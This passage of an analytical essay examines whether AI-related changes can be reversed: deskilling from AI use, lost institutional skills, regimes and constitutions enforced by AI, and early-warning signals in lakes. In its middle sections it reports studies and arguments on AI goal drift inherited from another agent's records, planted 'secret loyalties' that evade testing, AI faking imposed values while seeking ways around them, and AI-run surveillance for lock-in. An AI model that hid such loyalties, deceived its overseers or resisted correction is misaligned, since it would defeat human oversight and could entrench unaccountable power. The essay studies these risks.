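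The same persistence divides the population into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. This may be unfair, but it makes recovery easier, since some people can still do the work and could teach it. More varied AI output weakens the penalty for unoriginality, which lowers the reversal threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely moves the forward threshold. This improvement in AI could therefore make widespread adoption harder to undo without making it much easier to start.

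| Model | Where the fold comes from | Does complete, lasting withdrawal restore skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | People delegate more as the AI outperforms them | Yes, unless *ε* is 0 and no capability remains |
| Battu | Rebuilding is disproportionately hard at low capacity | Only if capacity is still above the boundary |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Lost skill makes working alone pay less | Yes |

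In two of the models, the obstacle to recovery is that people have reasons to keep using AI, which a ban overrides while it lasts. Battu's model is the only one in which people can stop using AI altogether, do as much exploratory work as before, and still fail to recover. They would also need training that raised their capacity above the boundary, or a period of more intensive practice that lowered the boundary below their current capacity. Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on how people relearn.

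### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 later ones done with the AI off. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

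The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

This is a worrying result, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months may explain it. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

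The doctors in the Polish study worked with AI on some days and without it on others, although Park and colleagues describe the result as a decline "when the AI is removed". The doctors may have paid less attention on the days without AI because they were used to its help. To find out whether skill returns, researchers have to remove the AI permanently.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

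| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but they were still learning, and their patients in the last phase were older. After adjustment, these doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start.

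For the experienced doctors, the odds after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier value. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is removed. Their trial cannot confirm this because they did not test the doctors without AI during the second phase, so skill may have fallen and recovered or never fallen at all. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

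A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a published comment, calls this a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Students who never learned

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with it over four 90-minute sessions scored 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it than students who had practised without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers showed no such deficit.

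This study is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study because it compared students who had different kinds of help. But it shows that the students learned less, not that they lost a skill they once had. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence of both. They also write that the students with hints "recovered fully", although that group had no deficit to recover from.

Whether withdrawing AI can restore a skill depends on whether the person had the skill before relying on AI. A doctor who has relied on AI for a year can fall back on decades of earlier practice, but a student who has always relied on it never developed the skill, so taking the AI away only creates an opportunity to learn it for the first time.

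### How fast lapsed skills come back

People usually relearn faster than they first learned. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and relearned them after various delays. After a month, he seemed to have forgotten most of the material, but relearning it took about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker retested people on a simulated flying task after breaks of up to two years. They had lost little of their skill, and regained what they had lost within minutes of practice.

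Knowledge can also last without use. Harry Bahrick tested over 700 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them fifty years earlier. They forgot a lot in the first few years but kept much of the rest for decades.

These results fit poorly with a boundary like Battu's for a single person. Someone who performs badly after a long break may still relearn quickly, so a test of current performance exaggerates what has been lost. Park and colleagues allow for this by setting *ε* at 0.25 for individuals, which shortens the time to regain half of full capability to 28 units.

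The studies of syllables, simulators and school Spanish, however, tested skills very different from medical judgement. The people in them had also stopped practising, whereas someone who works with AI may pick up new habits, such as waiting for a highlighted box on the screen. Battu proposes a better test, in which researchers would bring groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, give them unfamiliar problems, and offer retraining to some of them at random. If only present use matters, the groups should perform alike.

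### When the teachers have gone

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets it. Suppose careers last 35 years, the profession has equal numbers of people at every career stage, and every newcomer from today trains only with AI. After 20 years, 43 per cent of the profession would have trained without AI, and after 35 years nobody would have. If AI were withdrawn before then, the members who had trained without it could teach the others. If it were withdrawn later, the profession would have to reconstruct the skill from records or learn it from outsiders.

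In some of Park and colleagues' simulations, 2 per cent of people leave at each step, and newcomers start with the average capability of those who remain, so each generation begins lower than the last. If newcomers always start at 0.5, as they might with good schools, capability still collapses, but more slowly. Park and colleagues set *ε* at 0.01 for lost institutions, but no measurement supports this value.

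History suggests that some lost skills are much harder to recover than others. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. The need for these tools was obvious throughout, so motive and practice were not enough to recover the skills without someone to learn from.

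US government laboratories stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. When they needed it again about a decade later, few records remained and almost all the staff who had made it had left. Producing it again took years and tens of millions of dollars. The loss was reversible, at least for a rich government that badly wanted the material.

Battu's assumption that rebuilding needs a minimum base is therefore more plausible for a profession than for one person. The evidence from colonoscopy does not cover a profession that has fallen below that minimum, because all the Polish doctors and the experienced Norwegian ones had learned their work before the AI arrived and could still teach it.

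### Tipping points for a whole society

The broadest claim of this kind comes from a joint project of the University of Oxford and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* defines a boundary as the point beyond which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. The idea is modelled on planetary boundaries, environmental scientists' limits on how much pressure the Earth can safely absorb. The launch statement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), warns of "irreversible tipping points from which society cannot recover".

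So far the project has produced a list of risks. Its current framework names 45 boundaries in nine categories, including shared information, political stability, health, and financial stability. In the first report, Thomä and Caldecott say the definitions and thresholds are still "under preparation". A diagram in that report shows 1.5 °C for climate change and question marks for computing.

The report's numbers measure harms. For example, it estimates that mental ill-health costs about 2 per cent of American GDP, and suggests that AI could raise unemployment by 5 to 10 per cent in a pessimistic scenario. None of these figures shows a level of AI use at which a harm starts to reinforce itself, or what happens to the harm when AI use falls.

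Crossing a boundary in the project's sense also doesn't have to involve a tipping point. Costs can exceed benefits without any feedback, and people could then go back by using less AI. Thomä and Caldecott name one plausible obstacle to going back, which is that nobody can switch off AI agents that have spread across systems. They don't estimate how likely this is.

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group accepts that the thresholds differ between societies and can move, depending on safeguards, regulation and people's alternatives to the technology. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a society that passes a supposed boundary unharmed might have a more distant one. The project plans three years of work, including indicators for each boundary and studies of how AI causes each harm. To support the claim of irreversibility, it would also need cases in which a society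 reduced its use of AI and the harm remained.

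## How would enforcement by AI change the chance of reversal?

In most of the models of lost skill, people could recover by giving up AI for long enough. They would not have that option if AI systems ran the police and the army and had the task of keeping things as they are. No such arrangement has ever existed, so the claim that AI could make a regime or a constitution nearly permanent is an argument about feasibility, based on the reasons earlier regimes and rules ended.

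### Why regimes and rules have ended

| What ended them | Part of the model | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers died and their successors differed | Noise (a shock from inside) | AI systems do not age, and a successor can be an exact copy |
| Officials and soldiers defected | Feedback (each defection makes the next one safer) | Machines do the jobs whose holders could defect |
| Information decayed | Noise (small errors that add up) | Computers compare copies and correct errors |
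| Rivals won | Driver (pressure from outside) | Stronger defence, or no rivals if one power rules the world |
| Technology upset the balance | Driver, which also reshapes the basins | The regime controls research or gets new inventions first |
| Opponents organised | Available interventions | Surveillance and automated policing take these away |

There is little evidence on how much each cause matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be right, because a dictator who never grows old can still lose power in a coup or a war.

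Suppose a regime faces five independent dangers, each with a 2 per cent chance of ending it in any year. It would last about ten years on average. If AI removed four of the five dangers, it would still last only about fifty years on average. An argument that AI would make a regime nearly permanent must therefore address every danger that could end it.

For a dictatorship, automating the army and police would probably matter most. In Kuran's account of revolutions, a growing crowd protects its members, and soldiers may also refuse to shoot. Machines that never refused, and were numerous enough to suppress any crowd, would remove this protection. Each protester would no longer make protesting much safer for the next, so a small incident could not grow into a revolution.

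Automating enforcement does less to protect a regime from foreign rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime just by living better. Caplan argues that Soviet Communist Party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

### From stored goals to a state that nobody can overthrow

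Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It begins with how an institution could store its goals. Written laws become unclear as the world changes, because nobody can ask the people who wrote them about cases they never imagined. An AGI could discuss a constitution at length with the people who wrote it, including the difficult cases. The institution could then keep that AGI to judge new cases.

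Computers can preserve such a judge exactly by comparing several copies and keeping whatever most of them contain. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given place between checks, and the errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies, and about one time in two billion with 11.

If the copies are also far apart, no fire or earthquake can destroy them all. Very few natural disasters are worldwide, and AI could survive some that might drive humans extinct. If an eruption filled the sky with dust for years, for example, AI systems could run on nuclear power.

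An AI system's goals can change even if they are stored perfectly, because the system has to learn in order to be useful, and what it learns may alter its goals. The institution could respond by frequently resetting its working systems to a tested version. Before a major decision, it could start several copies of the original judge, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions. If some argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could prevent its systems from ever encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

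The institution would also have AI do everything it needed to survive, from commanding the army to producing energy, so people could not bring it down by striking or disobeying orders. It would watch them closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle space.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning a human-level AI to watch each person all the time, although they think much less would be enough. They estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain has, or somewhat more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. Watching everyone would be affordable only if computing became far cheaper or the world far richer. They expect both, and note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300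 per decade.

The last requirement is that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time, and wants to keep it. One country could achieve this alone, or most of the world's powers could agree to set up the institution together. According to the argument, nobody on Earth could then overthrow the institution.

The exceptions are alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that disrupt the whole universe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. They think the steps on storage and defence are solid but are less certain that people can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating.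 They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aliens aside.

Most of these steps are plausible individually, but the argument works only if they all hold together, and no one has tested them in combination. It also includes little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

### A constitution that AI enforces

MacAskill illustrates the argument with an example. After the invention of AGI, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI then either runs the country or acts as the final authority for all police and military AI. These systems obey the constitution and stop anyone from building others that do not.

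The rulers store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn, the rulers reload the original to check that those systems still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them. But the treaty would work only if each side could verify that all of the other's police and military systems were built to uphold it.

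Patell and Guest (2026) show in *Demonstrating Restraint* how hard that condition would be to meet. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. One option is to build AI systems that refuse any order to do so, but developers still can't make AI refuse reliably. The rivals would also have to be sure that every system they knew about would refuse, and that there were no others in secret data centres. Even a system that refused might invent something that people could use to carry out the attack themselves.

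AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to create a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Making a constitution permanent in this way would therefore also make any mistakes in it permanent.

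These difficulties are more serious for a treaty than for a dictatorship. A dictator does not have to prove to foreigners that the system works, or let them inspect it. But a dictator would still have to steer the AI systems and control their successors, and could lose power to them by failing at either.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all of this from the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders might start by protecting only their own positions and decide later which laws or values to make permanent.

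In the ball-and-valley picture, each period of secure rule makes the regime's valley a little deeper. By Kramers' formula, deepening the valley by about 0.7 times the noise strength doubles the average time before random disturbances end the regime. A regime could therefore keep doubling its expected life through a series of equal, fairly modest improvements.

But longer periods give a regime a chance of lasting forever only if each period is also less likely than the last to end in collapse. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and every period carries a 10 per cent chance of collapse. The regime then has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven periods, or 1,270 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of collapse instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has an 81 per cent chance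 of never falling.

MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. It would be hard to recognise at the time, because a government secure for only 10 years looks much like many others in history. Opponents would have their best chance early on, just as a lake is easiest to restore when it has only just passed its threshold.

A commenter on the post points out that this story assumes the rulers' motives stay the same. Each new period of power lets them entrench themselves further, but only if they still want to. MacAskill answers elsewhere that power is useful for almost any aim, and that giving it up may seem reckless to people who fear what their rivals would do with it.

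### Three ways to write the constitution

How reversible an AI-enforced constitution is depends mainly on whose instructions to change it the AI systems would accept.

| Who can change it | Position in the classification | For whom it is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, through a working amendment procedure | Reachable reversal threshold | Any group that can win enough votes |
| A few key-holders | Reachable for them, out of reach for others | The key-holders |
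| Nobody | Practically irreversible | Nobody, while enforcement works |

The first design can be very stable and still open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could prevent every revolt and still let people change the system by voting. AI enforcement might make some reversals easier. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, an AI army would follow the constitution, and the president could not win it over.

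The procedure would work only if the AI systems accepted amendments that restricted or replaced them, counted votes honestly, and left opponents free to persuade people. The last condition could fail without anyone breaking a rule. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that institutions and values sustain each other, and that AI built to follow people's existing preferences strengthens the values that support bad institutions. If most people got their news and advice from such systems, an amendment might never get enough support, even under a fair procedure.

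In the second design, the key-holders could change the constitution with a single order, while everyone else would have to persuade or overpower them. This design might also turn into the third by accident. Suppose there are five key-holders, any three of whom can change the constitution, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of dying or losing the key. If nobody replaces them, the chance that fewer than three keys remain after 50 years is about 74 per cent. Replacing them avoids this but brings back the problem that successors may want something different.

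In the third design, the constitution is practically irreversible for everyone, including the people who wrote it. It is not strictly irreversible, because a hidden flaw, a successful attack or an alien civilisation could end it, and the AI systems could stop enforcing it if their goals changed. It would be a metastable state with an escape time that nobody could calculate.

People with good intentions might still choose the third design, because a promise is less convincing if its maker can cancel it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that advanced AI could let countries make irrevocable commitments, such as to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation also hurt them. Such a commitment might prevent a war, but no one could call off the retaliation after a false alarm.

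A constitution can also be written to expire. MacAskill imagines a worldwide convention that adopts a constitution for one year and then renegotiates it. The arrangement would end unless people acted to keep it, so its opponents would only have to wait. According to the same comment, this protection weakens if each renewal lasts longer than the one before, because the world could then gradually become locked in.

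### Would the enforcers keep their goals?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots", meaning that it gradually stops working well as the things around it change.

This is a good reply to the view that immortality is enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely instead on resetting systems and checking them against an original, which no firm or nation has been able to do with its staff. But Hanson's point about software still applies to the original. After a thousand years of change, a constitutional judge might understand so little of the world that its rulings would be useless. The institution would then have to teach it a great deal, which could change its goals,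 or keep the world from changing.

Briefing the original could cause it to drift from its goal too, and researchers have already seen a similar effect on a small scale. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to this goal well under direct pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct course.

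A constitutional judge that reviewed a drifted system's work would be in a similar position. The institution could give different copies different summaries, but some system would have to write them. The experiment shows that a system can resist direct pressure and still pick up a fault from the records it reads. It involved current models in a simulated market, so it does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

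Identical copies also share their faults. In the earlier example, 11 copies were almost never wrong together because their errors were independent. But if one situation in 10,000 triggers the same mistake in every copy, the majority will be wrong in that situation however many copies there are. Reloading the original does not help, because it has the same fault.

Someone could also plant a fault deliberately. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to AI lock-in, describes a "secret loyalty", a hidden objective that a person trains into an AI system to gain political power later. The system passes its tests because the loyalty affects its behavior only in certain circumstances. If the constitutional judge had one, all its copies would eventually serve the person who planted it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using systems with slightly different backgrounds and examining their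 internal workings. More variety would make a shared fault less likely, but it would also give the systems more to disagree about.

Others expect AI systems to resist the people who try to control them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if people impose values by force, advanced systems will pretend to hold those values while looking for a way around them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can cross borders and police cannot frighten them into obeying. It adds that automation will leave these states with many unemployed and resentful citizens.

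MacAskill and Moorhouse take the opposite view, that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from people. Which side is right depends on whether developers learn to choose an AI system's goals reliably. If they don't, a dictator's AI systems may well rebel, but that would not necessarily free anyone else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the likely result of such a failure is rule by AI systems with goals nobody intended, which might be just as hard to reverse.

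### Would competition or a change of heart end it?

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls lock-in one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters, and governments' limited control over their territory. Competition between societies is the exception, because a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

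Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, explains why control would be a handicap in such a contest. A regime that pays for spies and restricts useful information has fewer resources for everything else. Resetting workers to an earlier version would be especially damaging, because they would only know how to do the jobs of an earlier economy. Hanson was writing about digital copies of human minds, but the same problem would arise with AI systems that had to learn on the job.

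Even a small handicap in growth adds up. If a regime's economy grows by 2 per cent a year and an equally large rival economy grows by 3 per cent, the rival economy will be about 2.7 times as large after a century and 19 times as large after three centuries. But the gap keeps widening only while economies keep growing. Once there was little left to invent, a regime that spent a tenth of its income on control would stay about a tenth poorer than its rivals, which might not be enough to make it lose a war.

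Competition could also end. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could in principle stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a large advantage for defenders. Karnofsky describes how each might come about. The first country with AI that automates research might, within months, gain a lead over the others equal to several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up space and agree not to attack each other, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to conquer. Hanson also worries about a world government and about places that are very easy to defend, so he and Karnofsky mainly disagree about how likely these conditions are.

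One country might find it very difficult to dominate the world. Patell and Guest point out that it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to an acceptable level. They consider it far from clear that AI could do this. If rivals believed that it could, they might attack first. An attempt at uncontested dominance could therefore start the kind of war that has ended many regimes.

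Hanson also objects to MacAskill's suggestion of giving the world time to reflect on its values, with international limits on how far any one country can outgrow the rest. He replies that a central power strong enough to enforce this could make its own values permanent. Of the three designs, a body with a fixed term or a working amendment procedure would be less dangerous than one with neither, though its members might still try to remove those limits.

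Rulers may also change their minds. A dictator might come to regret the regime or hand over power when old. Patell and Guest note that a country's aims can change a great deal, both because new people take office and because the same people come to want different things. They give this as a reason why rivals would not trust a peaceful government to remain so once it had overwhelming power, but it also implies that a harsh government might become less harsh.

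This kind of change is possible only if the AI systems still obey the rulers, as they would in the first two designs. Rulers who expect to be tempted, or who distrust their successors, therefore have a reason to choose the third design. MacAskill says that future technology might let people make their own beliefs and wishes permanent, so a ruler could choose never to have second thoughts. He also thinks dictators are less likely than others to reconsider, because they don't have to let anyone around them disagree.

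### A lake does not defend itself

Unlike a murky lake, a regime can notice that people are trying to reverse it and make reversal harder, a difference the lake models leave out. If a lake's managers need to cut the nutrient load to 0.39 to clear the water, a failed first attempt does not lower that threshold to 0.30.

Suppose it takes 100 units of pressure to bring down a regime, and its opponents can add 10 units a year. If the regime does nothing, they succeed in 10 years. If it raises the requirement by 5 units a year, they need 20 years. If it raises the requirement by 10 or more units a year, they never succeed.

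There is evidence that governments already use AI in this way. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest in China with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. The purchases also seemed to work, because weather that usually makes unrest more likely led to less unrest where police had already bought more of this AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing.

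Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, so they relied on fewer people who might refuse orders. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI supplier had produced about 49 per cent more software. Unrest therefore led to better surveillance technology, which the government could use against later unrest.

This is a real feedback loop, but Beraja and colleagues did not measure whether it is strong enough to create a stable state of its own. They also say that China's political stability does not yet depend mainly on AI. Because they studied a state that still employs human police and soldiers, their study supports one part of the lock-in argument but does not test the rest.

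A partial effort against a regime that defends itself may only warn it, whereas in the lake model even a partial cut in nutrients helps. Opponents therefore have a reason to act suddenly and in secret, but AI surveillance would make both harder. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes from earlier research that authoritarian governments last by combining subtle forms of control with repression that targets selected opponents before they act.

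However, defending a regime is expensive and can backfire. Harsh policing may anger people who had not cared about politics, and a government that keeps raising the threshold for reversal may run out of money. People can also bargain with a government, which has no equivalent in the lake example.

An AI-enforced constitution could respond to opposition by making reversal easier. For example, it might require a referendum whenever a tenth of citizens signed a petition for one. The AI systems would still watch for opposition, but they would organise the vote once enough citizens had signed.

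## Can a threshold be detected before it is crossed, and how should that affect decisions?

Managers who notice in time that a lake is close to its forward threshold can keep it from tipping, so they don't have to reverse the change. The lake's recovery from small disturbances may be a better guide than the murkiness of its water, which changes little until the lake tips.

### Slower recovery near the threshold

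In the ball-and-valley picture, the clear-water valley flattens as the load approaches the forward threshold, so a ball pushed slightly up the side takes longer to roll back. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. If *y* is a small distance from equilibrium, then

dy/dt = −λy,

and the disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). In the minimal lake model, the recovery rate λ is *b* − *r* · *f*′(*x*). At the threshold, *r* · *f*′(*x*) equals *b*, so λ is zero.

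The weather disturbs the lake all the time, so nobody has to do it on purpose. If the random pushes have strength *D*, as in Kramers' formula, murkiness varies around its equilibrium with a variance of *D*/λ. Two measurements taken a time *t* apart have a correlation of e^(−λt). Both the variance and the correlation rise as λ falls. The table gives them for the worked example, assuming pushes too small to tip the lake early.

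| Load | Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation one time unit apart | Variance (load 0.20 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| 0.659 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.89 | 8.5 |

The lake's recovery slows mostly as the load nears the threshold. At a load of 0.50, about three-quarters of the way to the threshold of 0.66, the lake still recovers almost as fast as it did at 0.20.

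Slow recovery doesn't prove that a threshold exists. In the lake with the gentler switch (*p* = 3), which has no fold, the recovery rate λ falls to 0.16 at a load of 0.46, and a disturbance there takes more than four time units to halve. Its managers would see much the same signs as managers of a lake about to collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews theoretical work that found the same problem. It also describes systems in which the basin narrows while its sides stay steep. These systems recover faster as they approach the threshold, so variance and correlation fall when a manager would expect them to rise.

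### Bass in Peter Lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the signals on a whole lake, Peter Lake. Small fish that eat water fleas dominated it at first. The researchers added 42 largemouth bass over two summers to the 39 adults already there, and in 2009 the bass produced more than a thousand young. The bass ate the small fish or drove them into hiding, and larger water fleas became more common. By August 2010 the food web resembled that of an unaltered neighbouring lake that already had plenty of bass.

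Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. At times in 2009 and early 2010, its variance was much higher in Peter Lake than in the neighbouring lake, and its recovery rate was close to zero. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

However, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the change was already under way when the signals appeared, so the experiment does not show that a manager would have been warned before the threshold. They also worked under what they call "ideal conditions", pushing the lake slowly, measuring it often and comparing it with a similar lake. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that such close monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

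Michael Pace led an experiment that tested whether acting on a warning could stop the change, which the 2011 experiment had not done. The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* describes how the researchers gradually enriched one lake with nutrients and stopped when its signals passed limits they had set beforehand. The algae soon declined to about the level in a lake that had received no nutrients. A third lake, which the researchers kept enriching, developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

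Two weeks was enough because the researchers controlled the nutrient supply and could stop it at once. The algae also declined without nutrients falling below their original level, so the experiment provides little evidence about lakes with hysteresis. Pace says in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that reducing nutrients from the start would be better than relying on warnings.

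Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that differences between parts of a lake can also warn of a bloom. Variance across an enriched lake changed before a bloom, as theory predicts, but there was no such change in an unenriched lake.

### Misses and false alarms

Warning signals are less reliable in ordinary monitoring records. Gsell (2016) examined five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly. Some signals appeared several years before the change, but different indicators often disagreed.

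In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested early warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes, including ones that had not changed abruptly. They classified only four of 18 records (two per lake) as shifts of the kind the theory describes. For each method, they chose the data preparation that gave the most correct predictions for the records that did shift. Most indicators still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

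Short records are probably part of the reason, since the median record covered 17 years. A correlation estimated from 17 yearly measurements is typically off by about 0.2, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a safe lake in the table (0.37) from one at a load of 0.60 (0.48). These results do not contradict those from Peter Lake, because the sensors there took more measurements in an hour than some programmes take in a year.

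False alarms also become a problem when few lakes are in danger. Suppose 5 lakes in 100 are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 80 per cent of them but gives a false alarm for 20 per cent of the others. It correctly flags 4 lakes and wrongly flags 19. A manager who acted on every alarm would be correct about one time in six.

### Signals in politics and finance

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that had looked for warning signals in real data. About 68 per cent reported success, 3 per cent reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. Most of the researchers already knew when the tipping point had happened, and failures are harder to publish, so the success rate for forecasts is almost certainly lower.

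About 12 per cent of the papers were in the social sciences, including work on politics, social behaviour, transport and financial crises. None reported a failure. Given how the same methods performed in lakes, this is more likely due to selective publication than to societies being easier to predict.

Thresholds are probably also harder to detect in societies. In Kuran's account of revolutions, people hide their opposition, so an observer who counts open dissidents sees a small, steady number until shortly before the regime falls. People also react to forecasts. If a regulator announced that a bank was close to a run, depositors might start one.

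Park and colleagues suggest looking for the same signals in tests of human skill as people come to rely on AI. This would require frequent tests without AI over many years, and few professions hold such tests. Where they exist, a fall in the average score would be a simpler warning, and it would work even if there were no fold.

### Shocks and fast-changing drivers

Recovery rate measures how steep the valley is near the bottom, but the size of shock a lake can absorb depends on how far away the boundary is. At a load of 0.50, the lake recovers almost as fast as a pristine one, yet a sudden rise in murkiness of just over 0.50 tips it. A hurricane can therefore turn a lake murky without warning signs beforehand, and a coup can bring down a government in the same way.

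When the driver changes quickly, there is too little time to measure the warning signals. In the worked example, the signals become noticeable at a load of about 0.60. Observers then have about 60 time units before the threshold if the load rises by 0.001 per unit, but only about six if it rises by 0.01, which is enough time for only a few disturbances to fade. Dakos and colleagues note that signals may sometimes precede rate-dependent tipping, where the speed of the change is itself the cause, but most methods assume a gradual approach. AI capabilities have advanced too quickly for this assumption to be safe.

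### Passing a threshold without tipping

As the earlier example of a load of 0.67 showed, a lake can pass its threshold without tipping if managers cut the load soon enough. Paul Ritchie and colleagues worked out how long such an *overshoot* can last, and in 2021 applied the idea to the climate. If the driver rises smoothly past a fold and then falls again, the longest safe time above the threshold is roughly

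t = 2/√(κR).

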